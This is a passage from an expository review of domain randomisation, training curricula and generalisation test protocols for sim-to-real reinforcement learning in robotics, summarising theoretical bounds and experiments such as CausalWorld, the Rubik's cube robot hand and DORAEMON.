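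It remains to find a good hand-made policy. If the versions differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy can go there, test which version it is in and then act optimally. The bound on the gap then grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. If some versions are almost identical, the policy may never identify the right one, but it can still learn to act well in it, and the bound becomes

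$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\Big).$$

If an episode is 100 times as long, this bound allows roughly ten times the total loss, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that in some sets of environments every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so no policy can guarantee a loss that grows substantially more slowly with $H$ across all sets. They note that without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H$, as in the block example.

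$D$ is an upper bound on the average time the agent needs to get from any state to any other. Assuming that such a bound exists rules out irreversible mistakes, such as a robot knocking its only block out of reach while testing its weight, which leaves it unable to use what it has learned. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can be as large as $H$, up to a constant factor.

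Real ranges are continuous, so there are infinitely many versions and the chance of drawing the real one exactly is zero. The bound then requires that training sometimes draws a context close to the real one and that the policy's return changes smoothly between neighbouring contexts. Leaving out logarithms and measures of the simulator's complexity, it has the form

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \lesssim \frac{D\sqrt{H}}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon,$$

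where $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing a context within distance $\epsilon$ of reality and $L$ measures how fast the return changes. Every extra variable can reduce $\nu_\epsilon$. For example, if "close" means within a band one tenth as wide as the range for each of CausalWorld's 14 variables, independent uniform draws come close with probability $10^{-14}$, and the bound becomes useless. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes the same objection: this probability shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the designer needs strong prior knowledge to choose the distribution. Practice is often kinder than the bound, because many variables hardly affect the task and need not be close.

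Data from the real system can supply some of that knowledge. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse a method that fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters to recorded movements of the real robot, choosing the mean and spread that make the recording most probable. They prove that, as the data grow, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread to zero. With unlimited data, the method would stop randomising and train on the real values alone. The proof assumes that different parameter values produce different recordings, which is not always true. If a robot always slides a block at constant speed, for example, the force depends only on the product of mass and friction, so the data cannot determine either value separately.

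Stronger results exist for *linear quadratic control*, a simplified problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, estimate the system from $N$ experiments and then train a controller on random systems around that estimate. They bound the extra cost on the true system by

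$$\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(GF^{-1})}{N} + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(VG) + \text{further terms that shrink with } N.$$

The matrix $G$ measures how much errors in the estimate harm control, $F$ is the information in each experiment, and $V$ is the variance of the random systems. Doubling the width of the randomisation multiplies $V$ by four, the same quadratic penalty as in the block example. Fujinami and colleagues therefore shrink the range as the estimate improves. With that choice, randomisation matches the best possible rate of improvement for large $N$, though their proof covers only fairly narrow ranges. When data are scarce, robust control, which guards against the worst case, does better.

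Other papers on the same simplified problem address whether training can find the best randomised controller. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent reaches the best controller for a finite sample of systems. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, give a different algorithm that keeps every intermediate controller stable, but they prove fast convergence only under an additional condition on the shape of the cost. These results cover linear controllers, so complete success in training is still an assumption for a neural network that pushes and grasps objects.

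A controller may also need memory to work at all. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers sets of systems that no single linear controller without memory can stabilise, although one that uses past observations can. For example, suppose an error $x$ doubles at every step and the motor either adds or subtracts the command $u$, depending on how it was wired. A controller $u = kx$ would need both $|2 + k| < 1$ and $|2 - k| < 1$ to work with either wiring, and no number $k$ satisfies both. A controller that remembers its last command can detect which way the motor moved and correct itself.

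Randomisation also needs a simulator that can produce many contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) proposes an alternative for cases where only one context is available. If the equations of motion are known, their derivatives can be used to estimate how each recorded step would have turned out with, for example, a slightly larger mass. The agent then trains on these estimates as well as the recorded steps. The error grows with the square of the distance from the training context, so the method suits small changes. It also assumes that the agent can observe the context.

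### Randomisation as training for invariance

Ahmed and colleagues distinguished changes that should not affect the agent's actions, such as a new colour, from changes that require different actions, such as a new mass. Domain randomisation is a series of interventions that can include both kinds, and the distinction helps explain when it works.

The policy with a camera in the earlier example learns to follow red things because every training block is red. If the simulator instead sets the colour at random, independently of everything else, colour carries no information about where the block is or how it will move. Reacting to colour then cannot raise the average return and will often lower it, so training with enough colours pushes the policy towards *invariance*, meaning that it takes the same action whatever the colour.

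If this explanation is right, the random scenes need to vary in the same respects as the real world, but they need not look realistic. A purple table with green stripes can help a policy learn to ignore table colours, while thousands of photorealistic images from one camera position do not prepare it for a moved camera. The objective rewards invariance only indirectly, and only for the scenes that occur in training. A designer can encourage invariance directly by adding a penalty when the policy acts differently on two images of the same scene.

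Invariance is the wrong goal for mass. The randomised policy in the block example pushes every block with a force of 2, so it is invariant to mass, and this is why it handles the nominal block badly. A policy with a sensor or memory can respond to mass while still ignoring colour.

Randomising variables independently can also remove useful correlations. Larger blocks are usually heavier, so a policy that sees a large block could reasonably start by pushing harder. In CausalWorld, where size and mass vary independently, the policy would learn that size does not predict mass. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible or inconsistent parameter combinations can lead a policy to learn the wrong invariances. Sampling density and calculating mass from density and size would preserve the correlation.

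### Measuring the benefit and the cost

Testing a policy under its training conditions may not reveal any benefit from domain randomisation. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies for a riderless bicycle, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. One policy was trained and tested in simulation without random physics or sensor noise. It stayed upright about as often as the randomised policy and was only slightly slower, at 2.6 metres per second. These scores average 4,000 agents but come from a single seed. On the physical robot, policies trained without this randomisation produced strong vibrations and fell immediately.

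In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two policies for a simulated quadrotor balancing an upright pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics. For the other, the simulator multiplied the masses, moments of inertia and motor response times by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, with new values every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics, the average reward was 440 for the fixed-physics policy and 643 for the randomised policy, or 46% more. During training, the fixed-physics policy had the higher reward, at 428 compared with 398.

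With 1,000 episodes, luck in the test conditions cannot explain a gap of 203 points. Luck in training might explain part of it, since Haridevan and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used for this comparison. On a simpler hovering task in the same paper, the final score varied by about 7% between five seeds, far less than the 46% gap here. However, the gap may not be due to robustness. The fixed-physics policy scored no lower under random physics than it had in training, so there is no sign that the changes of up to 10% harmed it. The randomised policy may instead have learned to balance better. Testing both policies under nominal physics would have distinguished between the two explanations.

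Two other papers varied the width of the ranges. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained agents on simulated tasks such as walking and spinning an object with a finger, either without randomisation or with one of four increasingly wide ranges. It then tested them, without further training, for ten episodes in each of 15 fixed environments. When the test environments lay around the nominal values, narrow randomisation often improved on training without randomisation, but wider ranges could undo the gain. The effect depended on the task and the algorithm, and no type of algorithm benefited consistently more than the others.

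*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares narrow, medium and wide randomisation ranges for a humanoid robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The robot's forward speed typically differed from the commanded speed by 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.20 with medium ranges. Results for sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The medium ranges' lead is unsurprising, because the researchers had adjusted them to balance robustness against accuracy on this robot. The poor result for narrow ranges is more informative, because it contradicts the rule that less randomisation always means better precision.

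The block example can explain why a wider randomisation range can reduce performance, but not why it could improve performance under nominal conditions, because a single force gains nothing there from varied training. A neural network that controls a walking robot might benefit, because random physics also disturbs the robot's movements, so the policy practises recovering from more positions.

*Physical AI* (2026) adds that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never draws values near that value. The policy is then cautious and still fails in deployment. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important physical properties first, randomising only what remains uncertain, and then testing both under nominal conditions and on values held back from training. A very wide range can also prevent learning, as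 happened with full randomisation in CausalWorld. Some methods therefore start with a narrow range and widen it automatically as the policy improves.

### Which factors matter most

Jin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of individual factors. They used imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on simulated demonstrations of five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as placing a cup and stacking bowls. Each training set had 100 demonstrations per task but randomised a different factor or combination of factors. They then tested the policies in simulation under unfamiliar conditions and on a real robot with no further training. The full study, which also covers other methods, includes more than 10,000 real-robot trials. The table shows the success rates averaged over the five tasks.

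| Randomised in training | Unfamiliar simulated conditions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| Table height, camera and background | 46% | 34% |
| All five factors | 53% | 38% |

The two spatial factors, table height and camera position, helped more than the three that mainly change the scene's appearance (background, lighting and irrelevant objects). Randomising all five together gave the best result on every task. The spatial factors had less of an advantage on some tasks. For hitting a block with a hammer, random lighting and random camera positions both gave 4.6% on the real robot.

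Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the policy sees and how it moves. That is plausible, since a policy that replays a memorised movement fails when the table is higher. Spatial randomisation may also help because the real camera and table never sit exactly where they do in the simulator, so it would prepare the policy for an error present in every real trial. The ranking also depends on how widely each factor was varied, and lighting might have ranked higher with a wider range.

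The same study tested how often to draw new values. In the experiments above, the simulator drew them once per episode. In a second set, it drew them at every simulation step, so the background, for instance, kept changing while the robot moved. The average success rate on the real robot rose from 21% to 27% for camera position and from 15% to 21% for background, but only from 13% to 14% for lighting. Jin and colleagues kept table height and irrelevant objects fixed within each episode because changing them mid-movement could make the task impossible.

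Constantly changing the background is a sensible way to teach a policy to ignore it, because no background lasts long enough to be useful, but the same approach would be a poor way to train a policy to infer a mass. If the mass in the block example changed before every push, past pushes would give no information about the next one, and even a policy with perfect memory could do no better than a force of 2. The policy in this experiment chose its actions from the current image and the instruction, without a history, so it could not have used past interactions to infer a mass even if the mass had stayed fixed. The result therefore supports frequent changes for visual factors but provides little evidence about physical ones.

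Jin and colleagues trained on simulations with deliberately unrealistic gravity, friction and bounce, but did not randomise physics. More realistic physics somewhat improved success on the real robot, though less than more realistic images did. The result comes from five tabletop tasks learned from demonstrations and may not hold for walking or flying, where small physics errors can make a robot fall.

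In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test of similar factors. They trained five policies by imitation on simulated demonstrations and tested them on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. When the simulation used random object positions, random lighting and backgrounds reconstructed from photographs of the real workspace, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in five of ten trials. It succeeded in three without the reconstructed backgrounds, four without random lighting and one without random positions.

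These numbers are weak evidence. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 81%, and even the drop from five to one could be due to chance. The evidence for random positions is somewhat stronger across all five policies. One never succeeded, but the other four together succeeded in 12 of 40 trials with random positions and 2 of 40 without them, which agrees with the larger study's finding about spatial factors.

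Li and colleagues also varied the width of the area in which the banana could lie during training, while the real-world test always used a 10-centimetre area. π0.5 succeeded in one of ten trials after training with a fixed position, three with a 10-centimetre area, four with 15, five with 20 and four with 30. The wider areas also had more demonstrations, from 300 at 10 centimetres to 2,700 at 30, so the extra data could explain the gains beyond 10 centimetres. Success fell at 30 centimetres despite more than twice as many demonstrations as at 20, but the difference is a single trial.

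## Curricula: changing the training conditions as the agent learns

A randomisation range that suits a trained policy can be far too wide for an untrained one. Reinforcement learning makes actions from better episodes more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. Suppose the robot hand receives a reward of 1 for pushing the block onto the goal and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy might succeed by luck in one of 200 episodes with a light block and a nearby goal, but in only one of 20,000 when mass, friction and goal all vary widely. A batch of 2,000 episodes then contains about ten successes in the first case and usually none in the second. If every episode scores 0, the algorithm has no better episodes from which to improve the policy.

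A dense reward makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the agents that failed under full randomisation in CausalWorld had a dense reward. A curriculum starts with conditions in which the agent sometimes succeeds and adds harder ones later. This only works if the skill learned early still helps in the harder conditions. For example, an agent that has learned to flick a light block towards the goal with a robot hand may have to unlearn the flick when the block gets heavier.

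### Scheduling interventions in CausalWorld

CausalWorld builds a curriculum from *intervention actors*, small programs that choose new values for some of the environment's variables. Each actor comes with four numbers:

$$(\text{first episode},\ \text{last episode},\ \text{periodicity},\ \text{time step}).$$

The actor intervenes if the current episode lies between the first and last, the number of episodes since the first is a multiple of the periodicity, and the episode has reached the given time step. With (100, 200, 10, 0), for example, it acts at the start of episodes 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 200. If two actors set the same variable at the same moment, the value from the actor later in the list takes effect.

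In the simplest case, domain randomisation, a single actor samples every variable throughout training, with a periodicity of 1 and a time step of 0. The ready-made random actor nearly does this, but according to CausalWorld's *Intervention Actors* page it leaves out the robot's joint positions, which have their own actor.

A three-stage curriculum for pushing could combine the ready-made actors like this, for 60,000 episodes in total:

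| Stage | What the agent meets | Actor added | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default block, goal and physics | None | – |
| 2 | A new goal in every episode | Goal | (10000, 59999, 1, 0) |
| 3 | Also a new starting position for the block | Block pose | (30000, 59999, 1, 0) |
| 3 | Also new physical properties, such as friction | Physical properties | (30000, 59999, 1, 0) |

The goal actor keeps running in stage 3, so the agent still practises what it learned in stage 2. Another goal actor with the schedule (30000, 59999, 10, 125) would also move the goal halfway through every tenth episode, since a ten-second episode has 250 steps at the default rate.

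This curriculum relies on someone guessing the right episode numbers. If the agent still can't push the block after 10,000 episodes, the goal starts moving anyway. CausalWorld passes an actor the current values of the environment's variables but not the agent's score, so a curriculum that advances only when the agent improves needs extra code.

### Automatic domain randomisation

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced a rule that does wait for progress. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, gives each variable a lower and an upper limit, and moves a limit according to how well the policy performs there. For training the hand's policy, it works as follows:

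1. Both limits of every variable start at the same value, taken from measurements of the real robot where possible. The first training environment is therefore a single, fixed one.
2. Half of the episodes are ordinary ones, with every variable drawn from its current range. In the other half, the program picks one variable at random, sets it to its lower or upper limit, draws the rest as usual and records how many goals the policy reaches. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.
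3. Once a limit has 240 recorded episodes, the program averages them and clears the record.
4. If the average is at least 20 goals, the limit moves outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inwards by 0.02. Anything in between leaves it where it is.

Each goal is one small manipulation, such as turning the cube so that a given face points up. The agent gets a new goal after each success, and the episode ends after 50 successes, or earlier if the agent drops the cube or runs out of time.

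Friction on the robot's surface shows how one range changes. The simulator multiplies the normal friction by $e^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda = 0$ means normal friction. Suppose training has already widened the range of $\lambda$ to between −0.40 and 0.40, and the next two updates both concern this variable (the averages are invented):

| | Limit tested | Average goals reached | New range of $\lambda$ | Friction, relative to normal |
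|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.67 to 1.49 |
| Update 1 | Upper, 0.40 | 23 | −0.40 to 0.42 | 0.67 to 1.52 |
| Update 2 | Lower, −0.40 | 8 | −0.38 to 0.42 | 0.68 to 1.52 |

The range is as wide as it was before the two updates, but it has shifted towards rougher fingers because the policy can't yet hold the cube with slippery ones. As the policy improves, the lower limit can move down again.

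A step of 0.02 changes the size of the cube by only 0.3%. By the end of training, the simulated Rubik's cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, which is about 50 net steps in each direction from the normal 5.7. The procedure also needs a lot of data. With 30 variables and 60 limits, updating each limit once takes about 14,400 boundary episodes.

A boundary episode fixes only one variable at its limit, and the others usually fall inside their ranges. A policy can therefore pass every boundary test and still fail when the cube is both unusually large and unusually slippery.

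### The Rubik's cube experiment

Akkaya and colleagues used reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, to train a policy with memory, and then ran it on a real five-fingered robot hand. A separate network, trained by supervised learning on simulated images, estimated the position of the Rubik's cube from three cameras. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy learned only to turn them without dropping the cube.

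Each test used the same sequence of 43 manipulations (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube), which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | Average successful manipulations | At least half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
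| Automatic ranges, long run | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, best long run | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In every row except the last, the cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. The 20% for the whole sequence is two trials out of ten. The researchers changed the network, the simulator and the training settings during the long runs, which lasted months, so only the first two rows compare the two methods fairly. All versions together used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

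A simpler task, turning a plain block to a given orientation, gave clearer evidence. With the same training time and settings, the policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 successes on the real hand, and the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. In simulation the first policy did better, with 42.5 successes to 40.5, but the simulated test used the hand-picked ranges, so that policy had the advantage of being tested on its own training conditions.

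The automatic ranges also ended up much wider than the hand-picked ones, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of gradual widening from the benefit of width. Akkaya and colleagues therefore trained new policies from scratch in simulation on four fixed sets of ranges, which the automatic method had reached at different points. On a common test, the policy with growing ranges improved faster than all four, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. Widening the ranges gradually therefore saved training time. The other policies might still have caught up eventually, although the researchers suspect that with wide enough ranges an untrained policy would get too little reward to learn at all.

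They also checked whether the policy used its memory to adapt to the physics of each new simulation. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the memory partway through a trial slowed the next flips, but they then sped up again. The researchers counted only trials that reached all 50 flips, since otherwise the hardest simulations would drop out early and the times would appear to improve without any adaptation. A second network, given the contents of the memory, predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50 to 60%, barely better than guessing. Mass probably matters less for turning a face, so storing information about it would help the policy less.

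### Looking for conditions that change the agent's behaviour

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ranges fixed and learns where to sample within them, whereas widening a range doesn't determine which values inside it the agent should practise most. This method and the range-widening method are both abbreviated ADR, which causes some confusion.

The active method runs the current policy in a randomised simulation and in a reference simulation with default values. A *discriminator* is a network trained to predict which simulation a short piece of an episode (a state, an action and the next state) came from. A group of sampling programs, also trained by reinforcement learning, proposes the contexts. Their reward is higher when the discriminator recognises the randomised episode more confidently. A further term pushes them apart so that they don't all propose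 the same context. The agent then trains on the proposed contexts with its ordinary reward.

In a simulated pushing task, the researchers varied the friction and damping of a puck. They trained agents on values from 0.67 to 1 times the default and tested them on values from 0.5 to 0.67, where the puck keeps sliding after a push and is harder to control. The active method did better than uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. The researchers also transferred five policies per method to small real robot arms for two tasks, pushing a puck and reaching a point. In 125 attempts per method and setting, the actively trained policies performed as well as or better than the others, and their results varied less.

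The criterion measures difficulty only indirectly. A heavy block moves less than a light one after the same push, so a discriminator could recognise the heavy block even if the policy handled it perfectly. The sampler would then keep choosing heavy blocks after the policy had nothing left to learn from them. The sampler can also favour impossible conditions. In a simulated moon landing, it at first concentrated on engines too weak to land with, and training produced a useless policy until the researchers removed those engines from the range.

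### Widening as far as success allows

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* presents a method called DORAEMON, which makes the training conditions as varied as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{p_{\text{train}}}\ \mathcal{H}(p_{\text{train}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge \alpha.$$

The *entropy* $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out a distribution is. For a uniform distribution, the entropy is the logarithm of the range's width. The designer must define success, for instance as having a block within 3 centimetres of the goal, and choose the required success rate $\alpha$.

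DORAEMON needs no special test episodes, because it estimates the effect of a new distribution by reweighting the episodes it already has. Suppose that 80 of the last 100 episodes had a light block, with 72 successes, and 20 had a heavy one, with 2 successes. The success rate is 74%. To find out what would happen with equal numbers of light and heavy blocks, multiply each light episode by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each heavy one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5:

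$$\frac{0.625 \times 72 + 2.5 \times 2}{100} = 0.50.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the equal mixture is just acceptable. However, the estimated success rate depends heavily on two successes with heavy blocks, which could be due to luck or skill. Four such successes would have raised the estimate to 55%. DORAEMON therefore limits how far the distribution can move in one update. If the success rate falls below $\alpha$, DORAEMON moves the distribution back towards conditions the policy can handle.

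The paper compares several methods on a seven-joint robot arm that has to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. All the policies were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator with 17 physical variables. The simulated test drew these variables uniformly from their full ranges.

| Training conditions | Success in simulation (10,000 trials) | Success on the real arm (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
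| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

LSDR, an earlier method, moves the training distribution to raise average performance over a fixed reference range. On the real arm it succeeded 14 times and DORAEMON 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the gap in simulation is too large to be explained by luck in the test conditions.

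The second row is the best evidence in this comparison that the order of training conditions matters. All ten of its policies trained on the exact distribution used in the simulated test, but none learned anything useful. Policies that started with narrower conditions did far better on the same test.

Automatic domain randomisation did much worse here than its success with the Rubik's cube might suggest. According to the paper, this is because each boundary result can change only one limit, whereas DORAEMON uses every episode to adjust all 17 variables. Akkaya and colleagues had thousands of processor cores to make up for this inefficiency, so the ranking might be different with more computing power. The comparison also comes from the inventors of the winning method.

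### Regret and learnability

Some curricula score individual contexts, often called *levels*, and train more often on the highest-scoring ones. One such score is *regret*, the best possible return in a context minus the policy's own return. This is the same formula as the sim-to-real gap, but it applies to any context instead of just the real one. Another score, *learnability*, applies to tasks with success or failure. If the policy succeeds in a context with probability $p$, the context's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the policy succeeds half the time.

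The reason for this formula goes back to learning by comparison. If the algorithm compares each result with the average $p$, a success counts as $1-p$ and a failure as $-p$. The average size of this signal, ignoring the sign, is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

It is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 when the policy succeeds once in 200 attempts, as the beginner did with the light block.

For four blocks, the two scores might look like this:

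| Block | Current success | Best possible success | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Heavy | 0% | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Too heavy to move | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Neither rule selects the impossible block, which a rule based only on failures would choose repeatedly. Regret ranks the heavy block first because it has the most room for improvement, but the agent never succeeds with it and so can't learn from a reward that only marks success. Learnability ranks the medium block first and gives the heavy block no priority until the agent begins to succeed with it.

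Regret is also difficult to calculate, because nobody knows the best possible return in advance. One estimate of it is the return of a second trained agent, and another is the best return the agent itself has achieved so far. Using the agent's own best return would give the heavy block a regret of 0, the same as the impossible one. Learnability needs only a count of successes, but randomness in the task can inflate it. If the block slips at random so that even a perfect policy succeeds only half the time, an agent with that policy would still get the maximum learnability of 0.25, although it has nothing left to learn and its true regret would be 0.

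### Practice that doesn't help with the target

Even a learnable context can teach the agent the wrong thing. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) challenges the usual assumption that any generated training task helps with the final one. In its example, a training task that changes only a box's starting position is aligned with the target task, while one that intervenes on the box's colour is not. Whether the advice to randomise colours holds depends on what colour means in the target task. If red boxes belong on the left and blue ones on the right, for instance, a curriculum that sets colour independently of the goal teaches the agent to ignore information it will need.

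Checking for this requires some knowledge of which variables cause which. Cho, Im and colleagues point out in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that an earlier method for comparing tasks by their causal models needs the true models, which are rarely available. Their curriculum estimates the causal differences between tasks from the agent's interactions. A designer working in CausalWorld already knows much of the causal structure and could use it to check such estimates.

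### Why training curves mislead

Under a curriculum, the training return $J_{\text{train}}$ can change because the policy has changed or because the distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ has, so a training curve no longer reliably shows whether the policy is improving. DORAEMON widens its distribution whenever success rises far enough above $\alpha$, so the policy can improve steadily while its training success rate stays at 50%. When DORAEMON narrows the distribution again, the training score can rise even if the policy hasn't improved.

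As automatic randomisation made the simulated images of the Rubik's cube harder, the vision network's error in estimating the cube's orientation rose from 5.0 to 15.8 degrees in simulation but fell from 8.9 to 7.5 degrees on a fixed set of real images. Stopping training because the simulated error was rising would have missed this improvement on real images.

Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that comparing agents in CausalWorld requires a standard set of test environments, because each agent's training curve reflects its own training conditions. Akkaya and colleagues tested on their hand-picked ranges, and the DORAEMON paper tested on the full range of every variable. But on its simulated benchmark tasks, the DORAEMON paper also used the full-range score to track the best policy during training. If researchers use test scores to choose which version of a policy to report, the result is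 too favourable, and they need a second set of conditions for the final test.

The amount of simulation must also be equal, including any episodes used only to choose the next conditions. Mehta and colleagues stopped training after the agent took a million steps in randomised simulations. The active method also runs a reference episode for every randomised one, but those steps did not count towards the limit, so it used roughly twice as much simulation as uniform sampling.

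On real hardware, even the same test can become harder over time. In 2018, an OpenAI policy for turning the block averaged 18.8 successes on the robot hand. When Akkaya and colleagues later ran the same policy on their modified setup, it averaged 4.0.

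## Test protocols: which variables change, how far and when

To build a standard test for trained policies, a researcher has to decide which variables to change, how far, and whether to do so before the episode starts or while the robot is moving. These decisions determine which failures the test can find and whether the researcher can trace a failure to its cause.

### Which variables change

Ahmed and colleagues defined twelve protocols, P0 to P11, for four CausalWorld tasks: Pushing, Picking, Pick and Place, and Stacking2. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses them to test its own reinforcement learning method and lists them as follows, where a *pose* is a position and an orientation.

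| Protocol | Variables that change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | Default values |
| P1 | Block mass | A |
| P2 | Block mass | B |
| P3 | Block size | A |
| P4 | Block pose | A |
| P5 | Goal pose | A |
| P6 | Block pose, goal pose | B |
| P7 | Block pose, goal pose, block mass | A |
| P8 | Block pose, goal pose, block mass | B |
| P9 | Block pose, goal pose, block mass, floor friction | B |
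| P10 | All | A |
| P11 | All | B |

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for the listed variables and keeps the others at their defaults. A protocol's score is the fractional success at the last time step, averaged over 200 episodes. All twelve protocols therefore take 2,400 episodes per policy, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of simulated time for a task with one block.

P1 to P5 each change one variable, which makes them useful for diagnosis. If a policy scores 0.9 under P0 and 0.3 under P5, the obvious remedy is to train with goals in many places. It is harder to choose a remedy for a score of 0.3 under P9, which changes four variables.

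But single-variable tests miss *interactions*, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Suppose that a policy never pushes with a force above 0.5, in the simulator's units. Under normal gravity, keeping a block in motion takes roughly these forces:

| | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Block mass 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The policy can push the heavier block on the normal floor and the lighter block on the rougher floor, so it passes both single-variable tests. It can't push the heavier block on the rougher floor, and only a test that changes both variables together will reveal this failure.

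The twelve protocols include both kinds of test but leave gaps. Mass is the only variable that changes alone in both ranges. Friction never changes alone, and no protocol puts just the goal pose or just the block size in range B. Comparing protocols fills some of these gaps. P8 and P9 differ only in friction, so a clear drop in score from P8 to P9 must come from friction. However, if a policy already scores close to 0 under P8, its score has almost no room to fall under P9, so the comparison does not show how friction affects it.

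Even the range A protocols are out of distribution for an agent that trained only at the default values, so a table of scores is hard to interpret without the training conditions next to it.

### How far they change

Kirk and colleagues classify test designs by where the test contexts lie relative to the training contexts. The examples below apply this classification to the block's mass and the floor's friction, with CausalWorld's range A as the training range for both.

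| Design | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Mass and friction vary independently | Mass 0.03, friction 0.4 |
| Combinatorial interpolation | Light blocks on rough floors, heavy blocks on smooth floors | Mass 0.035, friction 0.5 |
| Extrapolation in one variable | Mass and friction vary independently | Mass 0.08, friction 0.4 |
| Extrapolation in both variables | Mass and friction vary independently | Mass 0.08, friction 0.7 |

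The designs generally get harder from top to bottom, and each additional variable outside its training range adds to the difficulty.

In *combinatorial interpolation*, each value is familiar but the combination is new. Here, "light" means the lower half of the mass range and "rough" the upper half of the friction range. Because heavy blocks always come with smooth floors in training, the effects of mass and friction partly cancel out, and a policy can do reasonably well by always pushing with about the same force. The test block needs about a third more force than the average training block. An agent trained on all combinations would have learned to handle such blocks. Kirk and colleagues add that if two variables are very tightly linked in training, the policy can't learn that they vary independently, which makes every kind of generalisation harder.

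Extrapolation only makes sense for variables whose values have an order. A mass of 0.08 lies beyond 0.045, but a new game mode is simply unseen. In environments that generate each level from a random seed, the researcher can choose only how many levels the agent trains on. In Procgen, a set of such video games, the usual number is 200, and the test draws from all possible levels. An easier option is to train on all levels except a few and test on those few. Kirk and colleagues recommend this as the standard for reinforcement learning in general, though they admit that it tests for little more than memorisation.

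### Fixed, random and extreme conditions

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms at three distances from the default values. They used six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, holding a pendulum upright and making two simple robots walk, and varied two or three physical parameters in each. Every task has three versions:

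- In the *fixed* version, all parameters have their default values. The pendulum, for instance, has a length of 1.
- In the *random* version, the simulator draws each parameter from a range around the default at every reset. The pendulum's length is between 0.75 and 1.25.
- In the *extreme* version, it draws each parameter from just outside that range, on either side. The length is between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5.

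The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The drop in scores therefore results partly from this choice, and the comparison between algorithms is more informative than the drop itself.

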